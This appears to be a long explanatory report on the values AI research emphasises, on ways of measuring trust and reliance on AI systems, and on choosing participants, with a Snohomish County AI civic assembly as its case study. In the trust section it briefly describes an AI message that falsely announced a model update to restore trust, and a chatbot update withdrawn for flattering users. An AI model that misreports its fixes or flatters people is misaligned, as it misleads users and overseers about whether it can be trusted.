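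Efficiency is similarly ambiguous, because researchers can use a saving to do the same work with fewer resources or to do more with the same resources. The influential papers mostly meant the second. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued methods that need few resources, and none offered evidence that efficiency would help groups with little money or computing power. Birhane and colleagues conclude that efficiency, as the field practises it, favours organisations that are already large. They also found that the share of papers with at least one corporate author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% a decade later.

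One hundred papers is a small sample, and the most cited papers are not typical. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) looked for ten values in 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. They labelled about a thousand sentences by hand and used word lists to detect the values in the rest. Research in fields such as computer vision emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty, while efficiency was more characteristic of research on computer hardware and operating systems. Performance therefore looks like a priority of AI research in general, but it is less clear that efficiency is one.

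The larger study loses some detail because of its size. It puts fairness, bias, privacy and ethics in a single category, so it cannot show whether one is displacing another. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic labelling and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot and missed those expressed more subtly. The larger study's data end in 2022, before most of the research on today's language models.

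Neither study shows what individual researchers care about. As Birhane and colleagues point out, authors write conference papers to persuade reviewers, so the papers show what authors expect the field to reward. A researcher who cares about justice may still leave it out of a paper on faster training.

### How practitioners and the public rank values

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked three groups which values matter in AI: 743 people chosen to match the US population, 755 online crowdworkers of the kind who label data for AI companies, and 175 people who worked on AI. After removing inattentive respondents, they had 516, 607 and 140.

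The researchers took most of their 12 values from published ethics guidelines and tested the wording in pilot studies. Participants did not understand "non-maleficence" and "beneficence" well, so the researchers replaced them with "safety" and "social good". They dropped "trust" because it was too general and overlapped with transparency and accountability. In a community workshop that used the guidelines' original terms, organizers might have mistaken participants' confusion for indifference.

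Each respondent then chose the five values that mattered most for AI systems in general. In the representative sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. When Jakesch and colleagues asked how important particular values were in particular situations, the practitioners gave lower ratings on average than the public.

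People who worked on AI did not personally value performance more than anyone else. These results are evidence against the assumption that engineers care about performance while the public cares about fairness. They are also a reason to read the studies of research papers cautiously, since the pressure to put performance first may come from conferences and employers.

Part of the difference between practitioners' and the public's ratings comes from who works in AI. Women and Black respondents rated most values as more important than other people did, and the practitioner sample included fewer of both. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. About half of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with about a quarter of the public, which explains roughly 27% of the difference in how the two groups rated fairness. People who had experienced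 discrimination did not rate fairness as more important than others did, so a team cannot assume it knows which values a disadvantaged group will put first.

The practitioner sample is the weakest part of the study. It was small, and Jakesch and colleagues recruited it through Twitter and one company's mailing lists, which may have attracted people already interested in ethics. The survey also covered only the United States and came before ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people had used a language model. Later work has extended the study but not repeated it. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) used interviews to find out how people who build AI agents reason about ethical dilemmas, which a survey could not reveal, but it did not ask the public to rank the values again.

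### Making people choose

Rankings can mislead because someone can call both fairness and accuracy extremely important without saying which should take priority when they conflict. Jakesch and colleagues therefore also gave their respondents forced choices. They described an AI system, explained that protecting one value might weaken another, and asked which one the developers should prioritise. The system belonged to a bank, a medical clinic, a marketing company or a film-streaming service, and the options appeared in random order.

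| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Privacy or performance | Most people chose privacy |
| Privacy or fairness | Most people chose privacy |
| Safety or autonomy | Most people chose safety |
| Safety or transparency | Most people chose safety |
| Fairness or performance | The representative sample split almost evenly |

Respondents split evenly between fairness and performance overall, but their preferences depended strongly on the setting. The three groups combined favoured fairness for the bank and the marketing company, and performance for the clinic and the streaming service. In a statistical model that accounted for respondents' backgrounds, replacing the bank with the clinic moved answers 0.38 points toward performance on the study's scale, while a liberal political leaning moved them 0.23 points toward fairness. Together, the measured factors explained only 8% of the variation, so a team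 could not have predicted an individual's answer from their background and the type of system.

Transparency is the leading value in the research literature, but when it competed with safety, every group put safety first. People may still want a great deal of transparency where it does not reduce safety. The result suggests that a team that offers explanations instead of stronger protection against harm has different priorities from most of these respondents.

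The questions were seriously limited because they included no quantities. A person who chose fairness over performance might accept one extra error in a thousand decisions but not one in ten. A discrete choice experiment, a method common in economics, can measure such trade-offs. Participants choose repeatedly between two versions of a service that differ in several ways, such as the waiting time, the error rate and whether a human reviews each decision. Researchers then estimate how much each feature contributes to the choice. For example, if human review added 0.6 to a service's appeal and each extra week of waiting subtracted 0.2, people would, on average, accept a delay of up to three weeks in return for human review. These figures are invented, but a team could use real estimates to decide how many reviewers to hire.

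Jakesch and colleagues stress that even precise figures would not settle what the team ought to do. They suggest a more modest use of such results, asking developers to justify any decision that goes against a widely held preference.

### Whose efficiency

Delay and cost harm people, particularly those who have little money to fall back on, though critics of AI often treat efficiency as the value that crowds out all the others. The survey gives some reason to think that the public values efficiency too. Jakesch and colleagues told respondents that a high-performing system gives results that are useful, accurate and "produced with minimal delay", and performance was among the public's most frequent choices. Because the definition combines speed with accuracy, the answers do not show how much people value speed alone.

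A safeguard can hurt the people it is meant to protect. For example, a hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and promises that a person will review each one. A review takes half an hour, so ten reviewers each working 35 hours a week can complete 700. The backlog grows by 300 claims a week and reaches 3,000 after ten weeks. A new claimant then waits more than four weeks for money they may need for rent.

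Suppose the office instead lets software approve the straightforward claims and asks reviewers to check only the 300 that the software would refuse. Those reviews take 150 of the 350 available hours. The backlog disappears, and a person still examines every refusal. The office could spend the remaining 200 hours on appeals or dismiss five of its ten reviewers. Both plans are equally efficient in the narrow sense, but the first helps claimants much more.

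Communities can also ask for efficiency. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that staff at a rural clinic might want a diagnostic tool that works offline or over a slow connection, while a large medical centre might care more about whether the tool fits existing systems. A tool that needs less data and computing power could be the only one the clinic's patients can use. Birhane and colleagues found this kind of efficiency missing from the influential papers.

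NIST advises organisations to consider the resources that transparency and accountability measures require. That is reasonable, but an organisation can measure its own spending more easily than the hours that claimants lose on hold or appealing against mistakes. If it counts only its own spending, almost every safeguard will look inefficient.

A project that allocated donated food dealt with the problem by letting its stakeholders decide how much weight to give efficiency. To make a similar decision, claimants at the benefits office would need to know how long they would wait under each plan and how the office intended to use the 200 hours it saved.

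## How trust in an AI system is measured

A team that knows which values people care about still has to find out whether people trust its system and whether that trust is justified. To study trust, researchers give people questionnaires, observe what they do with a system's advice, or interview them about their reasons. These methods can give different results: a caseworker might report high trust in a model and still overrule it often. Neither fact would show whether the model works well.

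### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire in research on trust in AI is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

| Type | What the statements cover |
|---|---|
| Distrust (5) | The system is deceptive; it behaves in an underhanded way; I am suspicious of it; I am wary of it; it will have harmful results |
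| Trust (7) | I am confident in the system; it provides security; it has integrity; it is dependable; it is reliable; I can trust it; I am familiar with it |

Some of these statements describe the respondent's own attitude, while others, such as those about reliability and integrity, concern perceived trustworthiness. Familiarity is neither an attitude nor a perception of trustworthiness, since people can know a system well because it has failed them repeatedly.

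Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust. Many researchers therefore reverse the answers to the five distrust statements and average all 12 into one score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether this works for AI. They showed each of 1,485 US residents a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car. Each participant saw one system work well and the other fail. The failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

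Trust scores averaged 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and the results for the car were similar. The scale can therefore distinguish an obviously good system from an obviously bad one, though few real systems are so easy to tell apart.

The 12 answers did not rise and fall together in the pattern expected if one attitude lay behind them all. A model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than one with a single score, although it still missed one of the usual standards for a good fit. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report the two scores separately. They accept that the split may come partly from the wording, because people sometimes misread negative statements.

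A single score can also hide differences between users. Suppose a newcomer who knows nothing about a chatbot answers 4 to every statement. An experienced user trusts the same chatbot to write poems but checks every scientific reference it gives, and so answers 6 to every statement, including those about distrust. After the distrust answers are reverse-scored, the newcomer scores 4.0 and the experienced user 4.3. Their scores are almost the same, even though the newcomer has no basis for a judgment and the experienced user's trust may be well calibrated.

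The participants in this study were also watching videos and had nothing at stake themselves. Since trust involves exposure to risk, their answers are arguably better evidence of perceived trustworthiness than of trust.

Researchers have since developed scales for measuring trust in generative AI, which produces text or images. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) separates cognitive trust, which is based on judgments about a model, from affective trust, which is based on feelings toward it. The distinction matters because people can grow attached to a chatbot without thinking it is accurate. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) drew on 63 statements from older scales and used 12 interviews and two focus groups to find what those scales had missed.

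*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) presents a 10-item trust scale with three parts, based on answers from 934 people. People with higher overall scores used AI more often. But higher scores on one part were linked to less frequent use after accounting for the other two, a pattern the overall score alone would not have shown.

Newer scales fit the technology better, but their scores still depend on the respondent as well as the system. De Duro and colleagues found higher trust among people who were more extraverted and more open to experience, and lower trust among those higher in neuroticism. Two groups of users could therefore give the same model different scores because their personalities differ.

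### What people do with advice

Reliance is easier to observe than trust. Researchers can count how often people agree with an AI system's advice, or how often they change their minds after seeing it. They can also record whether people check the system's answers and whether they stop using it.

How much people say they rely on an AI system is only a rough guide to how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence more reported less reliance on the system, while those who used its explanations more reported greater reliance.

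Whether people check an AI system's answers is hard to interpret as a sign of trust without knowing what was at stake. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 people, found that participants often verified answers that mattered to their work or private lives but usually accepted answers to everyday questions. Someone may therefore leave an answer unchecked because a mistake would not matter much, and an employee may check everything because the employer requires it.

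People may abandon an AI system because they distrust it, but also because of its price or because they no longer need it. Others keep using a system because they have to, as when an office requires its caseworkers to use a model. Benefits claimants receive no advice from the model to follow or reject, so most measures of reliance do not apply to them. A team studying their trust would have to look at other behaviour, such as how often they appeal or whether eligible people stop applying.

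Following an AI system's advice is good only if the advice is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that took into account whether the advice was right, and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the experiments used lay people or online crowdworkers rather than specialists in the task, and seven used a simulated AI system. The experiments' results may not carry over to professionals who make similar decisions every day and answer for the consequences.

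### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure that ten of those 22 experiments use. A person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. The researchers look only at cases in which the first decision and the advice differed and one of them was right, and calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all those in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
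- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of all those in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and someone who always knew when to follow the advice would score 1 on each. Suppose a caseworker and a model disagree about 50 benefit claims:

| Situation | Claims | What the caseworker does | Ratio |
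|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, caseworker wrong at first | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80 |
| Model wrong, caseworker right at first | 20 | Holds firm in 8 | 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40 |

The caseworker follows the model in 36 of the 50 disagreements (72%), including 24 in which it is right and 12 in which it is wrong. They therefore give up a correct decision in 12 of the 20 cases where the model is wrong, which is overreliance. They follow good advice 80% of the time and bad advice 60% of the time, so their trust depends only weakly on whether the advice is right. A manager who saw only the 72% figure, or a high score on a trust questionnaire, might miss this and think the system was a success.

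The advice still helps overall. The caseworker would have got 20 of these claims right alone and 30 by always following the model's advice, but gets 32 right by using the advice selectively. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when a person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. This caseworker narrowly passes that test, assuming they never change an answer the model agrees with. However, they also reversed 12 correct decisions, and the claimants affected might want a stricter standard.

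Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. They analysed results from 199 people, who each judged 16 reviews with AI advice that was wrong half the time. One group also saw which words had most influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.30 | 0.39 |
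| Relative self-reliance | 0.72 | 0.69 |

People who saw the explanations were more likely to accept correct advice, although the result was only just statistically significant. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference. The explanations did not significantly change how well people resisted wrong advice. Unlike the caseworker, both groups relied too little on the advice, rejecting most of what would have corrected their mistakes.

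Later experiments show why a team needs both ratios. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted correct advice more often but resisted wrong advice less often when explanations included examples. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people were no better at catching the AI's mistakes. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

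The ratios can be calculated only if someone knows the right answer, which a benefits office may not learn for months, if at all. The caseworker also has to record a decision before seeing the advice, and many offices would not want the extra work. The ratios also leave out cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake, though these harm a claimant just as much as other mistakes.

### Interviews and diaries

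Interviews can reveal people's reasons for trusting or distrusting an AI system, which scores and behaviour do not. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a senior cardiologist wanted AI to "prove that it works safely in our patients and in our hospital". On a questionnaire, the same doctor might only have given a low rating. The interview shows what evidence the hospital could collect that might change that rating.

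Interviews can also challenge a team's design assumptions, such as the belief that a system gains trust by appearing certain. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, a study at an online clinic in Denmark, found that clinicians valued charts of the model's uncertainty because they expected such decisions to be ambiguous. They also liked to see factors both for and against a prediction, which resembled their own reasoning.

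People do not always know or remember why they trust something. *Generative Confidants* (2026) therefore combined interviews with diaries and chat transcripts from 24 people who often used generative AI for emotional support. The diaries recorded experiences soon after they happened, and the transcripts showed what the chatbot wrote. These records let the researchers examine how the chatbot's habitual phrasing shaped trust, an influence users might not have mentioned themselves.

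All 24 participants were frequent users, so the study provides little evidence about people who tried a chatbot for support and gave up. Samples this small also can't show how common a reason is. A team could use interviews to find the reasons and then a larger survey to count how many people share each one.

### How trust breaks and recovers

People's trust changes as they see a system succeed and fail. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves studied this process in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (2024). Their 300 participants judged whether a simulated AI had identified images correctly. Half saw animals and half saw shapes. Some images were familiar, such as a cat or a triangle. The rest were obscure animals or shapes the researchers had invented, so participants could reliably spot the AI's mistakes only on the familiar images.

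The AI was right on 80% of the first ten images, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. After the second ten, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals.

Participants used the AI's performance on familiar images to judge its answers about unfamiliar ones. Their odds of accepting its answer about an unfamiliar image were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. This is sensible if the AI is equally good at both, but otherwise it can mislead. A caseworker who sees a model handle simple claims well may start to trust it with complicated claims that the caseworker cannot check.

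Before the last ten images, most participants saw a message from the AI. Depending on their group, it apologised for its mistakes, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced an update to its model. One group saw no message. Although accuracy in the final phase was the same for everyone, trust recovered most after the announced update, ending above its original level and about 0.7 points higher than with no message. An apology was the next most effective message, and a denial was the least effective.

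The researchers had scripted the AI's answers in advance, so there was no update. A company could raise its trust scores in the same way without fixing anything. The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, since participants spent a median of 14 minutes on the survey and lost nothing when the AI was wrong.

### Following people over time

A 14-minute experiment can't show what happens when people use a system every day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) recruited 992 people to ask a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Participants were randomly assigned to a model that remembered earlier conversations, one that had information from a survey about them, or one that had no personal information.

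Participants came to see the AI as more competent and useful mainly through repeated use rather than personalisation. A rise in trust scores in the week after a launch therefore does not necessarily mean that the system has improved. The study also excluded anyone who missed a daily session, which is reasonable for an experiment but removes people who may have stopped because they disliked the advice.

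Those participants were paid to discuss assigned topics. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral thesis completed in December 2025, is closer to ordinary working life. It includes interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. It also includes laboratory experiments, one of which ran over four sessions in two weeks.

Trust and reliance developed differently across these studies. Some early experiences led people to rely on the AI too much or too little later on. Familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, perhaps because they had learned which errors were harmless or because they had stopped worrying about serious ones. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that the logistics professionals came to trust the tool while recognising its flaws. Their trust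 depended on the tool's transparency and consistency. Because they were looking back over several years, their accounts may be less accurate than repeated measurements would have been.

Trust does not always grow with use. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) studied students who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code. Their trust more often rose just after their first use in the study and more often fell after extended use. One possible reason for the contrast with relationship advice is that faulty code often fails visibly, while the effects of bad advice may take months to appear.

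Different parts of trust can move in opposite directions. In the three-wave survey reported in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants came to see AI as more reliable but less safe with their data. A survey that measured only overall trust might have shown no change.

Average trust scores can also change because some participants drop out of a study. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers' mean trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2 out of 5 after they saw an AI system's feedback on medical images. But 40 radiographers answered at the start and only 34 at the end, so dropout could explain part of the fall.

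### National and global surveys

The largest surveys measure trust in AI in general. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They asked how willing people were to trust AI systems, and 46% were willing. The figure was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. Reliance on AI was evidently more common than trust in it, since 66% of respondents used AI regularly, and about two-thirds of employees who used it at work had relied on its output without evaluating it.

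*How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asked respondents how beneficial and how concerning they found particular uses of AI, such as assessing cancer risk or eligibility for welfare benefits. It also asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, and 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% in the previous survey two years earlier.

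In October 2026, the US polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could still trust the chatbot they use every day.

Surveys like these can show governments where public concern is growing and how much support there is for regulation. A team can't use them to determine whether its own system deserves trust, partly because people's answers depend on the task. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* surveyed 57 clinicians about AI for different groups of patients. 75% said they trusted it for stable patients on a ward, compared with 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. A hospital that asked only about "AI in medicine" would get a figure that might not fit either group.

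General attitudes also depend on factors that no development team controls. Magana Arango and Shilton describe a common division of trust into three parts. Dispositional trust comes from personality, age and culture, and situational trust from circumstances such as workload and risk. Learned trust comes from experience and knowledge, including experience of how the system performs. Learned trust is the most likely of the three to reflect the system itself, and people who have never used the system have had little chance to develop any.

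### From trust scores to questions about the system

Even a perfect measure of trust would not measure trustworthiness. A team can still use trust findings as clues to what it should investigate. The examples below use some of the findings above and some invented ones.

| Finding about people | Question about the system | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians trust it less for critically ill patients | Does it make more errors, or more dangerous ones, for those patients? | Error rates by severity of illness |
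| A caseworker accepts 12 of 20 wrong recommendations | Does the display hide signs that the advice is wrong? | A comparison of the errors that caseworkers catch and miss |
| Claimants say that appealing is pointless | How often do appeals succeed, and how long do they take? | Appeal records |
| Trust rises after the team announces an update | Did the update reduce errors? | The same tests before and after the update |

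How the team should respond to users' trust or distrust depends on how reliable the system is. If clinicians distrust a system's results for critically ill patients, but tests show it is as reliable for them as for stable patients, the hospital can share the test results and let the clinicians examine cases. If the tests confirm the clinicians' doubts, the hospital should improve the system or restrict its use to stable patients. If caseworkers trust a model that often misleads them, the team should want their trust to fall until it has fixed the model.

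A target for higher trust would work against that last step. It would also reward whatever raises scores most easily, such as the fictitious update in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues. Pleasing people can have a similar effect, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot too flattering. A better target for the benefits office would be for caseworkers to abandon fewer correct decisions on the model's advice, without ignoring the advice when it is right.

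## Choosing who takes part

Clinicians, caseworkers and benefit claimants notice different faults in a system, so the faults a team hears about depend partly on whom it chooses to involve. The team has to list the groups the system affects and settle which decision they will help make. It then has to recruit people, make it practical for them to take part, and record who is missing.

### Listing the affected groups

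Including only users, the easiest group to think of, can leave out the people most at risk. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Humans?*, give the example of algorithms that help child welfare agencies decide where to place a child. Caseworkers use the algorithms, but the decisions affect foster children and foster families.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems and are affected by them, but have no direct relationship with them. Such people would not appear on a list of a model's users. The paper's examples include the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI and the moderators who made more than 8,000 Reddit forums private to protest the site's data deals with AI companies.

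A team can find such groups by asking questions about the system. The answers below are for an invented model that flags benefit claims for review.

| Question | Groups it adds to the list |
|---|---|
| Who operates the model? | Caseworkers and their managers |
| Whom does it assess? | Claimants, including those it never flags |
| Who depends on those people? | Their children and other relatives |
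| Who deals with its mistakes? | Welfare advisers and appeal tribunals |
| Whose records did the developers train it on? | Past claimants, some of whom no longer claim |
| Who stays away because of it? | Eligible people who fear an investigation |

People who never applied for benefits may be the most important group to include and the hardest to find, since the benefits office has no record of them.

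### Settling the decision

The decision being made affects who should take part. Every resident has a stake in whether a county should use AI at all, but the wording of a letter that tells claimants about a review mainly concerns claimants, especially those who find official letters hard to read. A team that recruits participants before it has settled the question may choose the wrong people.

Participants also need to know which decisions are still open. If the office has already bought the model, it should tell claimants that they can influence how caseworkers use it but not whether the office has it. Some people may then decline, which is better than their finding out halfway through.

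### Four ways to recruit

| Method | How it works | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | Researchers survey hundreds or thousands of people who match the population | Estimates how common a view is | Includes few members of small groups |
| Random selection with quotas | Organisers invite people at random, then choose a group from the volunteers that matches the population | Lets ordinary people study a hard question together | Has few seats, and only volunteers can fill them |
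| Targeted recruitment | Community organisations put the team in touch with affected people | Reveals particular harms and possible remedies | The organisation influences who comes |
| Open call | Anyone may respond | Can bring in problems that nobody thought to ask about | Favours people with spare time and strong opinions |

Open calls cost little, and public meetings usually recruit through them. In KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), a facilitator who used to collect public feedback for a city recalls that older, retired homeowners were often overrepresented, while younger working families were absent. But an open call can work well for people with a shared grievance. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker-led campaign that gathered data from many workers to investigate how algorithms set their wages.

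The choice between random selection and targeted recruitment is more contentious. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) argues that teams should begin with the people a system is most likely to harm. These people can point to specific changes, though they do not represent everyone. Random selection comes from political philosophy and is meant to make a decision legitimate. Young warns that it can dilute the concerns of those most affected with the opinions of people who have little at stake. Young acknowledges that targeted recruitment, which relies on lasting local relationships, is hard to apply to a commercial product that reaches very many communities.

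The two methods suit different questions. Claimants the model wrongly flagged can explain what went wrong better than randomly chosen residents can. If the remedy would cost taxpayers money or make other claimants wait longer, those people deserve to be heard too, and a random sample is a fair way to include them.

### What a sample can show about a small group

Young's worry about dilution has a basis in arithmetic. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people, roughly the number Anthropic consulted about rules for a language model. A group that makes up 1% of the population will supply about ten of them. For a yes-or-no question, the usual 95% margin of error is

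1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of people who answer yes and n is the number who answered. The margin is widest when p is 0.5. For the whole sample it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. For the group of ten it is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 10), or about 31 points. If five of the ten object to a system, the true figure for their group could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, and even that range is rough because the formula works poorly for so few people.

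A larger survey is an expensive solution, since halving the margin takes four times as many people.

| Respondents from the group | Margin for the group | Size of general survey needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 points | 10,000 |
| 400 | 5 points | 40,000 |

Researchers can spend less by oversampling, which means deliberately recruiting more of the group than its share of the population. They might survey 100 members of the group and 900 other people. Suppose 80% of the group and 20% of the others object to the system. Counting every response equally gives 260 objections out of 1,000, or 26%, which overstates opposition in the population. Weighting each group by its true share gives 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 20%, or 20.6%.

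That figure is accurate, but it is barely higher than the 20% among everyone else, and it doesn't show that four-fifths of the group object. Oversampling therefore helps the group only if the researchers report its answers separately.

The margin of error also accounts only for chance in who was selected, not for any differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't.

A small assembly may include nobody from a small minority. If organisers chose 40 people at random, there would be about a 67% chance (0.99^40) that none came from a group making up 1% of the population. Quotas can guarantee seats, but only for characteristics the organisers thought to include. An assembly that matches the population by age, gender and ethnicity may still include nobody who has ever claimed benefits.

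### Recruiting through organisations

Kim and colleagues looked at how 37 AI projects found their participants. Most often, the projects' researchers recruited participants themselves, usually through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups. They tended to recruit users or people who create and label data. Some projects explained why they had left a group out. One team that built a tool for healthcare workers did not involve patients because they were harder to engage and had a less direct relationship with the tool.

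Kim and colleagues also interviewed five people who had recruited for such projects, all of whom relied heavily on personal networks. Contacting strangers had mixed results, and one interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a collaboration. But another saw a danger in asking only familiar organisations, because "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests".

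A good partner organisation already has the community's trust, which a university or company may lack. But it also has its own priorities and limited staff. One collaboration with a nonprofit broke down just before the organisation was due to start using the algorithm, although its chief executive had been enthusiastic at first. An interviewee thought that inviting the nonprofit to many more meetings, including technical ones, might have helped.

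Kim and colleagues found their interviewees through their own networks and did not interview any of the community groups, so their study has the same limitation as the practices it describes. The community groups might give different reasons for not answering a researcher's email.

### Paying people and removing barriers

Participants give up their time, and people on low incomes can least afford to do that unpaid. If an organisation helps recruit them, its staff need to be paid too. One of the five interviewees recommended mentioning the money early, but said that an unexpected offer of payment from a stranger can look like odd marketing research. An introduction from someone the person knows makes the offer more believable.

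Payment to a participant on means-tested benefits may count as income and reduce their next benefit payment, so a team should check the rules before promising anything.

Some barriers have little to do with money. Several projects in the study let people take part online or at times that suited them, which helps carers and shift workers. But a team that works only online will miss people without a reliable connection. The need for legal and ethical approval can also keep people out. One interviewee left out a group because including it could have added years to the research. They later regretted this, believing that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

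### The Snohomish County assembly

Snohomish County, in Washington State, used random selection with quotas in 2026 to choose people to advise it on how its government should use AI. Local journalists had reported that city officials in the state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. In July 2025 the county council voted 3–1 to hold a civic assembly, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*. Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, organised it.

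The organisers sent letters to 15,000 random addresses and used a selection tool to draw a representative group of 40, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. They also delivered about 250 letters by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people who might have no permanent address. This detail comes from Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article supported by a company whose chief executive spoke to the assembly. Of the 40 selected, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final decisions.

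The assembly met over three weekends in May and June. Participants received childcare and $500 for about 40 hours of work, or about $12.50 an hour, which is less than the state's minimum wage.

On the first weekend, participants questioned experts and studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including number-plate readers and a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One participant wondered aloud why they were there if the county already used them. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes such as an emergency call about a heart attack, in which an AI phone system failed to detect how serious it was. They then drafted recommendations and voted on them anonymously on the third weekend. A proposal needed 80% support to pass.

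Sanford (2026) reported in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that the assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. Members were unanimous on just one, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. Others would require the county to tell residents when they are dealing with AI, and to have an employee check any algorithmic result that harms a resident and offer a way to appeal. The assembly also called for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

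A proposal that AI should not replace an entire department or class of job received 79% support and failed. If all 29 people voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 needed. Eleven of the people originally selected were absent, so their attendance alone could have changed the result.

The organisers' choices also limited the discussion. Facilitators kept the group to the question of how the county should use AI, and one participant complained that they dismissed concerns about the environmental impact of data centres. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, which the facilitators agreed to include as an appendix. The county executive kept county employees from speaking to the assembly to protect the assembly's independence, but participants then could not question the people who would have to follow their rules.

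Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the council had agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the recommendations. The council received the final report on 8 July, and Richmond's (2026) *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* reported that it recognized the assembly's work, which did not mean it had adopted the recommendations. Before the presentation, councilmember Jared Mead had told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt every recommendation, but that it would be disappointing to "file them away". The assembly therefore reached only placation on Arnstein's ladder.

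### Recording who is missing

The fall from 40 people to 29 shows why a team should record how many people it invited, how many replied, and how many came and stayed, broken down by group. If most of those who dropped out worked at weekends, for example, the remaining members would no longer match the population, even though the original selection did. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement for a discussion of the project, mentions only the 40.

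Kim and colleagues found that many projects did not document their recruitment well enough for others to learn from it. Papers tended to describe what had worked, while interviewees described the failures. Kim and colleagues recommend also recording refusals, since these can show which communities are absent and why. A refusal may also be evidence about trustworthiness. One interviewee pointed out that researchers arrive after whatever their university has already done to a community. If a tenants' group turns down a meeting because a previous project took its data and never returned, the team learns something about how it would need to behave.

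### Whether AI agents can stand in for absent people

Some researchers have tried sending AI agents to speak for people who cannot attend. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that interview a person and then represent them in a written discussion with other agents. A separate AI system drafts the resulting policy and revises it as the discussion continues.

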